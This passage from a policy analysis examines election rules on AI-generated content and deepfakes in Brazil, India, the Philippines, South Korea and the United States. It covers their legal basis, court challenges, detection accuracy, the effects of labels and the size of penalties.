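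The public may also never have had a chance to comment on a draft of the 72-hour blackout or the ban on chatbot recommendations. A headline from 20 January 2026 in Viva's *TSE terá como novo presidente ministro Nunes Marques* reported that the draft kept the 2024 AI rules. If so, the court added both measures later.

India's Election Commission issued its advisories without consultation and very close to voting. The first came out on 6 May 2024, after two of the seven rounds of the general election and a day before the third. The second came 20 days before Delhi voted, and the third 13 days before Bihar did. A party could change its next poster in that time, but it would struggle to set up the record-keeping that the third advisory required.

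Rules written quickly often need revision. The Philippine commission amended its resolution after 57 days, and MeitY was proposing stricter labels two months after its 2026 rules took effect.

The clearest example is an advisory that MeitY sent to AI companies and platforms on 1 March 2024, a week after an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist had angered the government. The advisory told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was still under test or unreliable, and to report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

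The ministry had published no draft, and nothing in the Information Technology Act required a company to get permission before launching a model. It was also unclear who had to apply, since every language model is unreliable to some degree. Start-up founders and investors protested. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on social media that the permission requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups, though the text did not say so.

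India's MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, 14 days after issuing it and the day before the reports were due. The new version dropped the report and the permission requirement, which had resembled a licensing system. Companies could release an unreliable model as long as they labelled its output as possibly wrong.

The ministry corrected its mistake in two weeks, which no parliament would have managed, and this limited the damage. But any small company that postponed a launch in early March because of the advisory did so unnecessarily. A consultation would probably have exposed the problem before the advisory went out, because the objections were obvious to almost everyone who read it.

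General laws can be rewritten too. The EU changed the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties applied. The difference is that companies had years of notice of those duties and learned of the delay before they had to comply.

### Do sector rules delay general laws or prepare them?

Sector rules could delay a general law by dealing with the most visible problem. Once campaign deepfakes are illegal, lawmakers have one less reason to finish a difficult bill, and companies that oppose the bill can argue that existing rules are enough.

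India fits this account best. Its government relied on existing acts until 2026, when it accepted that it might need a separate AI law. The sector rules may have given it more time to decide, but they didn't settle whether it needs one.

Sector rules are harder to blame for the delay in Brazil. The Senate passed Bill 2338 nine months after the court adopted its first AI rules, so those rules didn't stop the Senate. Motta attributed the delay in the Chamber to the unfinished report, the agenda and the Senate, not to the court. The Chamber also put off the vote until after the election, but it would have done so even without the court's resolution.

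South Korea offers some evidence that sector rules can lay the groundwork for legislation, since its lawmakers started from a rule much like the election commission's labelling standards before they chose a deepfake ban. The general AI law followed 372 days after the ban, so the Assembly evidently remained interested in AI. But the two laws have so little in common that lawmakers probably learned little from the first about how to write the second.

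## Do these rules survive legal challenge?

People who challenge these rules in court usually argue that the regulator had no power to make them, that they restrict free speech more than the constitution allows, or that no statute provides for their penalties. An act of parliament largely avoids the arguments about power and penalties, but it can still be challenged on free speech grounds.

Courts have ruled on very few AI rules so far, so most of the evidence comes from challenges to earlier rules that the same regulators made under the same powers.

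### Brazil's Supreme Court and the 2022 disinformation rules

Article 105 of Brazil's elections law lets the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issue instructions for carrying out the law. The court must first hear the political parties at a public hearing, and must publish the instructions by 5 March of the election year. It can't restrict rights or set penalties that the law doesn't contain. In 2021 Congress amended the Electoral Code so that the court may regulate only matters that a statute specifically authorises. On a strict reading, the court can explain the law but can't ban something Congress never banned, such as a deepfake made with consent.

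Under Article 16 of the constitution, a law that changes the electoral process can't apply to an election held within a year of it. The court's resolutions avoid this delay because they are supposed only to implement existing law. If a resolution issued in March of an election year makes new law, the court is changing the rules for that year's election, which Congress may not do.

The Supreme Court has taken a much more generous view of the TSE's power. The test case was the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.714* of 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off and more than seven months after the deadline. It banned people from spreading claims they knew to be false, or had seriously taken out of context, if the claims affected the integrity of the vote. Once the TSE ordered a platform to remove a post, the platform had two hours to comply, or one hour around polling day, before fines of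 R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour began. The TSE's president could extend a ruling to identical posts and could block a platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeyed. The resolution also allowed the temporary suspension of accounts that habitually spread disinformation.

The Prosecutor-General's office (PGR) sued the next day, in case ADI 7261. Its petition, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade com Pedido de Medida Cautelar* (2022), argued that the TSE had created bans and sanctions that no law contained, and had expanded its president's powers at the expense of the full court.

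Justice Edson Fachin refused to suspend the resolution. Fachin (2022) wrote that the Supreme Court should defer to the TSE so close to the run-off, and even allow it some regulatory experimentation. He pointed out that the TSE's standing code already banned such falsehoods, and that lawmakers in 1997 knew nothing of fake news.

In December 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the whole resolution. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025), Fachin held that the constitution gives electoral courts the job of regulating campaign advertising and protecting elections. He acknowledged that Congress was considering bills on fake news, but reasoned that the TSE couldn't protect a current election with bills that had not yet passed. He rejected the charge of censorship because the courts acted only after publication and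 only during the election period.

André Mendonça, the only justice to dissent, would have struck down the suspension of accounts and whole platforms because it blocks all future speech, including lawful speech. He accepted the rest of the resolution, including the hourly fines, although he thought Congress should generally make rules this broad.

Mendonça's view has gained influence since he became vice-president of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral. The 2026 amendments are also more careful about removing and suspending accounts. The new article 38-A lets a court order a profile's removal only if the user is proven to be fake, anonymous or a bot and has repeatedly committed election crimes or published falsehoods the electoral courts have already recognised. The owner must have a chance to defend the profile, and a judge who suspends one must say for how long.

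ADI 7261 is a strong precedent on regulatory power, but there is reason to discount it slightly. A challenger has to persuade judges whose colleagues wrote the rule, and who sometimes wrote it themselves. Three of the TSE's seven seats always belong to Supreme Court justices, and Alexandre de Moraes was the rapporteur for the 2022 resolution at the TSE before voting at the Supreme Court to uphold it.

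The case is a weaker precedent on speech. It concerned known falsehoods about voting, and the justices could rely on an earlier ruling that nobody has a fundamental right to spread fake news. The deepfake ban also covers videos that contain no false claims and were made with the consent of everyone shown. The TSE reduced this problem in September 2026 by limiting the ban to realistic material in electoral advertising.

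Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. Zimpel and Marques (2025), in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7261*, criticise the TSE for taking over Congress's role, using vague criteria and concentrating the power to punish. Iannuzzi, Santos and Souza (2026), in *A Inteligência Artificial e a Proteção da Vontade do Eleitor*, defend the 2026 AI rules as filling gaps left by legislation that can't keep up with technology. But a need for rules doesn't show that the TSE may write them. The Supreme Court made a better argument, that the constitution had already given the electoral courts the job of protecting elections.

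The TSE's rules on platforms' liability have separate support from a 2025 Supreme Court ruling. Poffo, Archegas and Furtado (2024), in *Desafios na Regulação de Big Techs*, had questioned whether the TSE's 2024 resolution was constitutional, comparing it with Brazil's 2014 internet law. Under that law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it had ignored a court order, while the TSE made platforms liable for some posts without such an order. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that the 2014 rule was partly unconstitutional and expressly left the TSE's own rules in place. IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026) also treats the ruling as preserving the separate electoral regime.

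Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, welcome the chatbot rules but list the 72-hour blackout, the reversed burden of proof and the fit between the platform rules and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling among the points that need care. The blackout is probably the easiest to challenge, because it bans even labelled, truthful content and no statute mentions it.

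### Where Brazil's deepfake penalties come from

The TSE avoids most of the argument about penalties by relying on ones already set by statute. Candidates can lose their registration or seat under a 1990 law on abuse of power. The Electoral Code makes it a crime to knowingly spread false facts about a candidate during a campaign, and it applies the same punishment to people who make or sell videos containing such claims.

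The ordinary fine for a deepfake has a weaker basis. The court fined Evandro Leitão R$15,000 under article 57-D, which sets fines of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for anonymous campaigning online. But he had posted the video himself and did not hide his identity, so his conduct is hard to fit within the article. Defendants who argue that this is effectively a new penalty have a serious argument under article 105, though the court's settled practice is against them.

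### Did the July 2026 ordinance come too late?

Ordinance 463, which sets out what platforms and chatbot companies must include in their compliance plans, appeared on 30 July 2026, almost five months after the deadline. The court recognised that deadline in its calendar for the previous election, TSE (2024), which listed 5 March as the last day for issuing instructions.

The defence is that the duty itself was imposed on time. Article 125-B, adopted in March, already required the plans, listed their minimum contents, made them a condition for selling political advertising, and left the terms and deadlines for the court's president to set later. The ordinance also creates no fine of its own (TSE, 2026).

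But the ordinance goes beyond procedure. It set the threshold of five million users that determines which companies must file a plan. It also allowed technical audits and introduced "direct regulatory supervision", under which the court can demand data from a company that files no plan. Nunes Marques signed it alone, although article 105 requires a public hearing with the parties. If a court president could fill in any outline after the March deadline, the court could meet that deadline by publishing little more than headings.

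The ordinance would probably survive a challenge, because the Supreme Court upheld the 2022 resolution, which was issued much later in the year and carried much heavier penalties. But the 2022 rules were justified partly by an emergency, and there was none in 2026, since the electoral court could have written the details in March. The threshold and the audits are the parts most open to challenge.

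There doesn't seem to have been a legal challenge to these rules, and several large companies complied. X (2026) filed a plan that also covers its chatbot, Grok. Telegram's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers the service's public communication features. A company that has already filed has little reason to sue, and the most likely challenger would be one the court had publicly listed as a defaulter.

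### What India's Election Commission and ministries may do

The Election Commission of India draws its power from article 324 of the Constitution, and the leading case on that article is *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner*, reported in 1978. After a mob disrupted counting in a Punjab constituency in 1977, the Commission cancelled the poll and ordered a new one, although no statute clearly covered the situation. The Supreme Court held that article 324 is a "reservoir of power" for cases that the law does not cover. But if Parliament has made a valid law, the Commission must follow it, and it must always act fairly and in good faith.

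In *A.C. Jose v. Sivan Pillai* (1984), India's Supreme Court held that the Election Commission couldn't override election law. The Commission had ordered voting machines for some polling stations in Kerala, although the law provided for ballot papers, and the Court ordered a new vote at those stations. But in 2002, the Court told the Commission to make candidates disclose their criminal records and assets, because no law covered the matter and voters had a right to know.

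The Commission's AI labelling advisory looks more like the 2002 disclosure rule than its use of voting machines, because no statute tells parties how to label AI material and labels give voters information. The advisory's 10% figure doesn't contradict the information technology rules, which require only "prominent" labels from platforms, because a party can meet both standards. The Commission would face legal difficulty if it tried to attach a fine or prison term, because its power to fill gaps in running elections doesn't include creating crimes.

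MeitY has a worse record in court. In April 2023 it amended its platform rules so that a government fact-check unit could identify online content about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such content up risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The satirist Kunal Kamra and others sued in the Bombay High Court. The two judges who heard the case disagreed with each other in January 2024, and in September a third, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with the challengers, so the court struck the amendment down.

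Chandurkar accepted all the main objections, finding that the rule went beyond the Information Technology Act, that the three words were too vague, that platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves, and that the rule made the government the judge of claims about itself. He held that the right to free speech doesn't include a right to receive only true information, so the state couldn't justify the unit as protecting free speech.

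The 2026 rules on synthetic content avoid the worst of these faults. They define the material by whether it looks real, which is easier to judge than whether a claim is misleading, and no official decides what is true about the government. They mainly require labels, which leave the speaker's message in place. The three-hour removal limit is more vulnerable because a platform with so little time to judge a notice will usually obey it, and the Bombay court was worried about this chilling effect.

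The rules may also cover companies that the Act does not. The Act defines an intermediary roughly as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record for another person. This fits a social network, but an image generator creates the record itself. Its maker could argue that it isn't an intermediary and that rules for intermediaries can't require it to embed metadata. This is a good argument, but a company that wins with it could lose any claim to the intermediaries' shield from liability.

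The government also won in September 2025, when the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the SAHYOG portal and to the use of section 79(3)(b) for removal notices. The court held that X, as a foreign company, couldn't claim the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. An Indian user or comedian is therefore better placed to bring a challenge than a foreign platform. No court seems to have decided yet whether the 2026 rules are valid.

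MeitY's proposal to make platforms obey its advisories would be easier to challenge in court than the labelling rules. Parliament gave the government power to make rules, but requires it to publish them and lay them before Parliament. An advisory skips both steps, so making advisories binding would let the ministry avoid the conditions on its power.

Financial regulators can also lose in court, even when their power to act is not in doubt. In 2020 India's Supreme Court agreed that the Reserve Bank could tell banks not to serve cryptocurrency businesses, but struck down the ban as disproportionate because the Reserve Bank hadn't shown that these businesses had harmed the banks it regulated. The Reserve Bank's draft guidance on AI models is much milder and leaves firms free to use the technology.

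### The Philippine commission and private speech

Philippine precedents are the least favourable to a regulator. In 2013 the Catholic diocese of Bacolod hung a banner on its cathedral that divided Senate candidates into "Team Life" and "Team Death" by their votes on a contraception law. The election commission, COMELEC, ordered the diocese to remove the banner because it exceeded the size limit for election posters.

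The Supreme Court sided with the diocese in *Diocese of Bacolod v. COMELEC* (2015). It held that COMELEC's powers over campaign material apply to candidates, parties and media franchises, and that the agency had no legal basis for regulating private citizens' own speech. The Court allowed that private speech whose main purpose is to endorse a candidate could be limited, but only through narrow limits set by law.

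During the 2022 campaign, COMELEC's teams removed posters that volunteers for the presidential candidate Leni Robredo had put up on private property. In *St. Anthony College of Roxas City v. COMELEC* (2023), the Court held that this was unconstitutional because no law let COMELEC regulate such posters, and the commission's own resolution couldn't take the place of a law.

These rulings explain why the plan to make supporters register their fan pages was in trouble in 2024. They also threaten the surviving part of Resolution 11064, which prohibits deepfakes by "any individual". COMELEC tried to strengthen its position by classifying social media as mass media, which would bring them under its constitutional power over media franchises. But in 2015 the Supreme Court also struck down a COMELEC ban on campaign posters on buses and taxis, holding that power over a franchise doesn't extend to what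 a vehicle's owner expresses on it. COMELEC's argument is weaker still for Facebook users, because they have no franchise.

Philippine courts allow a resolution to define an offence only if a statute makes breaking the resolution a crime and the resolution stays within the statute. In *People v. Maceren* (1977), officials had banned fishing with electricity under a law that punished the use of poisonous substances. The Supreme Court threw out the charges because the law didn't mention electricity.

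The labelling duty for candidates passes this test fairly easily. The Fair Elections Act regulates campaign material, lets COMELEC write rules to implement it, and makes violations of those rules an election offence. The deepfake offence for private citizens has a much weaker legal basis. As COMELEC quotes it in the resolution, the Omnibus Election Code punishes false reports about matters such as the printing of ballots, the postponement of an election or its "general conduct". That covers a fake video announcing that the vote has moved to Tuesday, but probably not one of a senator taking a bribe, because it concerns a candidate and not how the election is run.

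*Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014) is another obstacle to compulsory removal. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the justice department block online data without a court order. COMELEC therefore had good legal reasons, as well as practical ones, to ask platforms to remove posts rather than order them to. Nobody seems to have asked the Supreme Court to review Resolution 11064.

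### What a statute protects against in South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly banned deepfakes and set the penalties by statute, so nobody can argue that the election commission exceeded its powers by imposing the ban. Open Net Korea's constitutional complaint of 1 October 2025 therefore concentrates on freedom of speech.

Open Net's main objection is that article 82-8 bans a technique regardless of what it is used to say. The ban covers satire, reconstructions of real events, a candidate's own video explaining her policies, and people who use a virtual persona because they fear retaliation for their politics. Open Net argues that the offence of publishing false facts already deals with harmful deepfakes, and that the election commission had taken this view before the ban.

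The Constitutional Court has been strict about restrictions on election speech. Open Net cites decisions from 2022 and 2023 in which the Court wrote that "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". In the 2022 decision, it found that bans on banners and printed material from 180 days before a vote went too far, and the Assembly later shortened the period to 120 days. The Court asks whether the legislature could have reached its goal with a milder measure. The Assembly will find this awkward to answer because its committee first favoured a labelling rule.

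The government can reasonably reply that the ban lasts 90 days, applies only to realistic material, and leaves people free to make the same argument in text, drawings or ordinary video. A label can also disappear when someone copies a clip. But these points don't justify making a labelled video of a candidate reading her own manifesto a crime with a minimum fine of 10 million won.

The Constitutional Court doesn't appear to have decided the case. Six of its nine justices must agree to strike down a law, and the Court often gives the Assembly time to amend a law instead of annulling it at once. It could also dismiss the complaint if Open Net can't show that the ban directly affects its own rights. The first known conviction over an election deepfake, in Ulsan, came under a separate provision on false information, so the 90-day ban wasn't at issue.

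California's experience shows the risk is real. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down the state's 2024 law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating freedom of speech. Free speech protection is stronger in the United States than in South Korea, but California's law was narrower than South Korea's because it covered only deceptive material.

### The FCC after *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin*

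In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI voices are "artificial" under the 1991 law on automated calls. At the time, judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as they had for forty years. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

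*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) made it easier to contest the FCC's interpretations of telephone law. Previously, a company that disliked an interpretation had to challenge it in an appeals court soon after the agency issued it, and many trial judges treated it as binding after that. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial judges aren't bound by these interpretations. A company sued over an AI call can now argue that the FCC misread the law, and judges in different states may reach different answers.

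The FCC's AI ruling should still hold up fairly well because it depends on the ordinary meaning of "artificial", and a judge can find that a computer-generated voice is artificial without deferring to the agency. A defendant could argue that Congress in 1991 was thinking of recorded messages, not software that holds a conversation, but the statute lists artificial voices separately from prerecorded ones. Rules that the FCC added to the statute are more vulnerable to challenge. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its requirement that consumers consent to each seller separately, because the agency had gone beyond the ordinary meaning of "consent".

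The Supreme Court decided a similar free-speech case in 2020, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*. Political callers asked the Court to strike down the rule requiring consent for calls to mobile phones. The Court left the rule in force but struck down its exception for calls collecting government debts, because the exception favoured one subject over others. A charity or business that still needed consent could raise the same objection to the exception the FCC is now considering for political AI calls.

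### Losing a rule without losing a case

Rules also disappear for political reasons, and so far this has happened more often than defeat in court. MeitY withdrew its permission requirement for AI models after two weeks, before any judge considered it. COMELEC's AI rules expired. The FCC's commissioners could vote to exempt political callers, which would leave the AI ruling valid but covering much less.

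Brazil's rules are legally secure but depend on who sits on the electoral court. Its ministers serve two-year terms, renewable once, and they narrowed the deepfake ban in September 2026 without changing its text. *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans* (Martins, 2026) contrasts the court under Moraes in 2022 with the court under Nunes Marques, who changed a rule in May 2026 so that he and Mendonça could take charge of political advertising cases. It also describes pressure from the United States, where technology companies have moved closer to President Trump during a trade dispute with Brazil. A court president who wanted to avoid a confrontation could accept weak compliance plans without repealing any rules.

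Congress could also take back some of the power. An electoral code that the Chamber of Deputies passed in 2021 would have let Congress suspend TSE rules that went too far, but it was not in force when the court adopted its 2026 rules.

South Korea's ban is the hardest to remove politically, because the Assembly would have to vote to soften a popular law. A bad statutory rule can therefore last longer than a bad resolution, which a commission can correct in weeks.

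### Which instruments are most exposed?

The table ranks the main instruments by how likely a court would be to strike down an important part of each if someone brought a good case. The ranking excludes political risk, which for several instruments is greater than the legal risk.

| Rank | Instrument | Risk in court | Political risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COMELEC Resolution 11064, ban on deepfakes by private citizens | High: two Supreme Court rulings protect private speech, and the offence stretches the statute | Already lapsed after the elections it covered |
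| 2 | South Korea, article 82-8 | Fairly high on speech: a total ban with criminal penalties and a complaint filed | Low |
| 3 | India, MeitY's 2026 synthetic content rules | Medium: a similar route failed in Bombay, but these rules are more precise | Medium: the ministry revises them often |
| 4 | Brazil, Ordinance 463 | Fairly low: it came after the deadline, but has no fine of its own | High: it applies only to the 2026 elections |
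| 5 | Brazil, AI articles in Resolution 23.610 | Fairly low: the Supreme Court backs the TSE's power, though the blackout is vulnerable on speech | Medium: a new majority can reinterpret them |
| 6 | FCC ruling on AI voices | Low: the statute's own words support it, even without deference | High: an exemption for political calls is under consideration |
| 7 | Election Commission of India advisories | Very low: they impose no penalty for a court to strike down | Medium: the Commission can withdraw them at any time |

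South Korea and India are the hardest to rank against each other. India's rules can be challenged both for exceeding MeitY's powers and for restricting speech, while South Korea's article 82-8 can be challenged only on speech. South Korea's ban still ranks as more vulnerable because it stops people from publishing lawful, labelled and truthful material, under threat of prison. An Indian court could strike down the three-hour limit or exclude image generators from the rules and still leave the labels in place, but the South Korean ban has no milder part that would remain during the 90 days it applies.

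## What limits enforcement?

Courts have left most of these rules standing, but regulators have penalised very few people under them. Part of the difficulty is that officials have to establish that a video is synthetic before any hearing.

### Detecting synthetic content

Detection software gives each video a score, and whoever runs it sets the cut-off above which a video counts as fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also leads to more false accusations against people who posted genuine footage. Researchers often compare detectors by setting each one's cut-off so that it wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos.

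Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos. To imitate reposting, they compressed each video between one and 20 times, with settings copied from services such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. At the 1% cut-off, no detector found more than 15% of the fakes. Many detectors look for faint traces that AI leaves in the pixels, which compression erases. One of the best, WaveRep, separated real from fake videos well at first but did little better than guessing after five rounds of compression.

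In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in detection for fake footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. When they simulated reposting, their specially trained models went from catching an average of 46.0% of the fakes to 1.4%.

Detectors do better when developers keep retraining them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a commercial detector from their own company, BitMind, that learns from a constant supply of new fakes. Successive versions improved, but at the 1% cut-off its video model still found only 24% of a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024.

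Even paid tools struggle to tell real political images and videos from fake ones. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos from social media, mostly about American politics. Nine commercial tools classified between 49% and 94% of the images correctly, and three tools that accepted video classified between 45% and 77% of the videos correctly. About 82% of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three. The tests date from September 2025 and the tools may have improved since, although the 2026 studies give little reason to think that video has become easy to classify.

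Suppose a platform scans 100,000 campaign videos, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector as good as BitMind's would find 240 of the fakes and wrongly flag 990 genuine videos, so about four in five accusations based on its results would be false. A much smaller share would be false if a court examined only videos that someone had complained about. If half of 100 such videos were fake, the same detector would flag 12 fakes and probably no more than one genuine video. But it would miss the other 38 fakes, so a negative result would be weak evidence that a video is genuine.

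Detection software is therefore more useful to a judge with one disputed video than to a platform that has to check everything. Yet some rules depend on mass checking. India requires large platforms to verify users' declarations about their posts by technical means, and Brazil's blackout requires platforms to recognise new synthetic content within hours.

Human reviewers don't reliably distinguish AI-generated clips from genuine ones either. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. Participants were right about 55% of the time and mistook about a third of the genuine clips for AI. The specialists did no better than the students. None of these studies seems to have tested Aegis, the program that South Korea's election commission uses.

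Brazil now lets judges make the accused prove that a video is genuine, so judges don't have to establish that it was manipulated. But the electoral lawyer Alberto Rollo warns in The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* that manipulation is hard to identify with certainty even with forensic analysis, so some disputes may still outlast the campaign.

Marking AI content when a tool creates it would avoid much of the guesswork. But Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and that some platforms strip metadata when people share files.

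### Do labels change what people believe?

Brazil, India, the Philippines and South Korea have all relied on labels, on the theory that voters will discount content they know is artificial. Experiments only partly support this theory.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one post each with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect that would move the average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 44th percentile. The label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief about twice as much and also made people less willing to share.

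Those experiments took place in late 2023, when fewer people knew what generative AI could do. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, half with AI images (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). In the labelled groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's confidence that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label had about the same effect.

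The labels also led people to rate unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the direct effect, so if platforms missed five fakes for every one they labelled, the added trust could cancel the benefit. This is a pessimistic reading, because the increase came mainly from genuine photographs and was too small to distinguish from zero for unlabelled AI images alone. But a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 people, in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the same experiments, labels lowered belief in posts and willingness to share them, even when the posts' claims were true.

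Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain why this might happen. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge true and false claims, some with AI images and others with ordinary photographs. Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. They seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it describes only the picture's origin.

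This side effect would matter in a country like the Philippines, where most of the altered election claims that fact-checkers examined in 2025 used simpler tricks than deepfakes. An old photograph with a false caption needs no AI label, so it may look more trustworthy beside posts that have one.

A deepfake can also influence people who have been warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In one of their three experiments, 275 participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was −0.29 among those who heard slot-machine noise in place of the confession, 2.14 among those who watched the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those who were told it was fake. The warning removed nearly two thirds of the effect, but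 many people still held the invented confession against him. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two more experiments in which a warning only partly reduced the effect on judgments of guilt.

Labels on text have less consistent effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, and being told that AI wrote a message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible.

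None of the experiments seems to have taken place in the four main countries, and most tested small labels on single posts. A notice that fills 10% of the picture, as India's Election Commission requires, might work better, but it would still appear only on material from parties that comply. Complying can also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, since studies cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that people can engage less with content that carries an AI label.

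### People and companies that are hard to reach

Private messaging is the largest gap in several countries. WhatsApp and Telegram are the main channels for political content in Brazil, according to The Rio Times, but the electoral court's advertising rules exempt private chats and closed groups. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at PUC São Paulo, told the newspaper that the text gives the impression that these services are immune to electoral rules. WhatsApp also can't search messages for deepfakes on a regulator's behalf, because it encrypts them in a way that prevents the company from reading them.

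To police content on encrypted messaging apps, a regulator would have to break the encryption, which would expose everyone's conversations. It can instead ask for limits on how far messages spread. WhatsApp already limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, which slows the spread of fakes without anyone having to read the messages.

A court can order a platform to delete an anonymous post, but it can't fine the author without knowing who they are. Brazilian law requires commercial platforms to keep records of users' access for six months, and a judge can order a company to hand them over. Those records may lead to a phone line, or only to a service that hides the user's location. Even a successful search may end after the election. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that some South Korean politicians consider it unrealistic to police every item that supporters make on their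 own initiative.

AI developers are often abroad, and election rules mostly cover campaigns and platforms. Fernando Neisser, who teaches electoral law at the university FGV São Paulo, criticised Brazil's March 2026 rules for this focus. If users, courts and even the federal police struggle to identify a fake, he asked The Rio Times, "how can we expect Instagram to detect it?" His criticism applies less to July's Ordinance 463, which covers large services that generate synthetic content. But the ordinance does little about small services or models that people download and run on their own computers.

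Even so, a duty on developers could reach some of the most convincing fakes. In Liang and colleagues' tests, human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators, which anyone can download, but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. Commercial generators come from identifiable companies with customers, so a law can require those companies to mark what their products make. Such a duty may reach fewer of the most convincing fakes as open-source generators improve.

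A regulator needs some way to make a foreign company respond. One way is to require it to appoint a local representative, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does for large companies. In 2024, the social network X closed its Brazilian office after a dispute with Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had ordered it to block certain accounts. On 30 August, after X refused to name a representative, Moraes ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil, acting for the Supreme Court rather than the electoral court. X then named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid about R$28.6 million in fines, and the service returned on 8 October.

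Brazil's block of X worked because X wanted its Brazilian users back. It also cut more than 20 million people off from a major political forum in the weeks before municipal elections, a heavy penalty for other people's disobedience. The threat of a block means little to a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Brazil.

A duty on platforms is usually easier to enforce, because large platforms have local staff and advertisers. It works best when someone has already identified the fake. A platform can reliably delete a video that a judge has identified, along with exact copies, but if it has to find fakes itself, it faces the detection problem.

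### What the penalties are worth

The table compares the maximum fines, using approximate exchange rates. The figures for the EU come from Pawelczyk and colleagues.

| Rule | Who pays | Maximum fine | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, the elections-law fine that courts apply to deepfakes | People behind the campaign material | R$30,000 (minimum R$5,000) | $6,000 (minimum $1,000) |
| South Korea, 90-day deepfake ban | Anyone who breaks the ban | 50 million won (minimum 10 million) | $35,000 (minimum $7,000) |
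| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI companies | 30 million won | $21,000 |
| EU AI Act, labelling duties | AI companies and organisations that use their systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue | $17 million or more |

Brazil's maximum fine of R$30,000 is a minor expense for a serious campaign. It is about 0.03% of the roughly R$88.9 million that a presidential candidate could spend before the first round of voting in 2022, and just under 1% of the roughly R$3.2 million limit for a federal deputy candidate. The Rio Times reports that legal experts consider the fines too low to deter abuse. But the same fine could ruin a volunteer, and so could South Korea's minimum fine of 10 million won.

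The gap is much wider for companies. Meta had revenue of about $164.5 billion in 2024. The AI Basic Act's maximum fine equals about four seconds of that revenue, while 3% of it would be about $4.9 billion. The hourly fines in Brazil's 2022 disinformation rules could reach R$3.6 million a day, enough to make a platform act quickly.

The size of a fine matters less if people rarely pay it. South Korea has imposed three known penalties, about one for every 7,000 posts that its election commission flagged. At that rate, even the maximum fine of 50 million won averages about $5 per flagged post. This estimate is rough because one person can be responsible for many posts, but it suggests that catching more people would deter more than raising the maximum.

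Losing an election threatens a politician much more than any of these fines. In Brazil, a candidate can lose their registration or seat over a campaign deepfake. The electoral court has used this power over false claims made without AI. In October 2021, it removed Fernando Francischini, a state deputy in Paraná, almost three years into his four-year term, because he had claimed in a live video on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. Supreme Court justice Kassio Nunes Marques briefly reinstated him in 2022, before a panel of the court reversed that decision.

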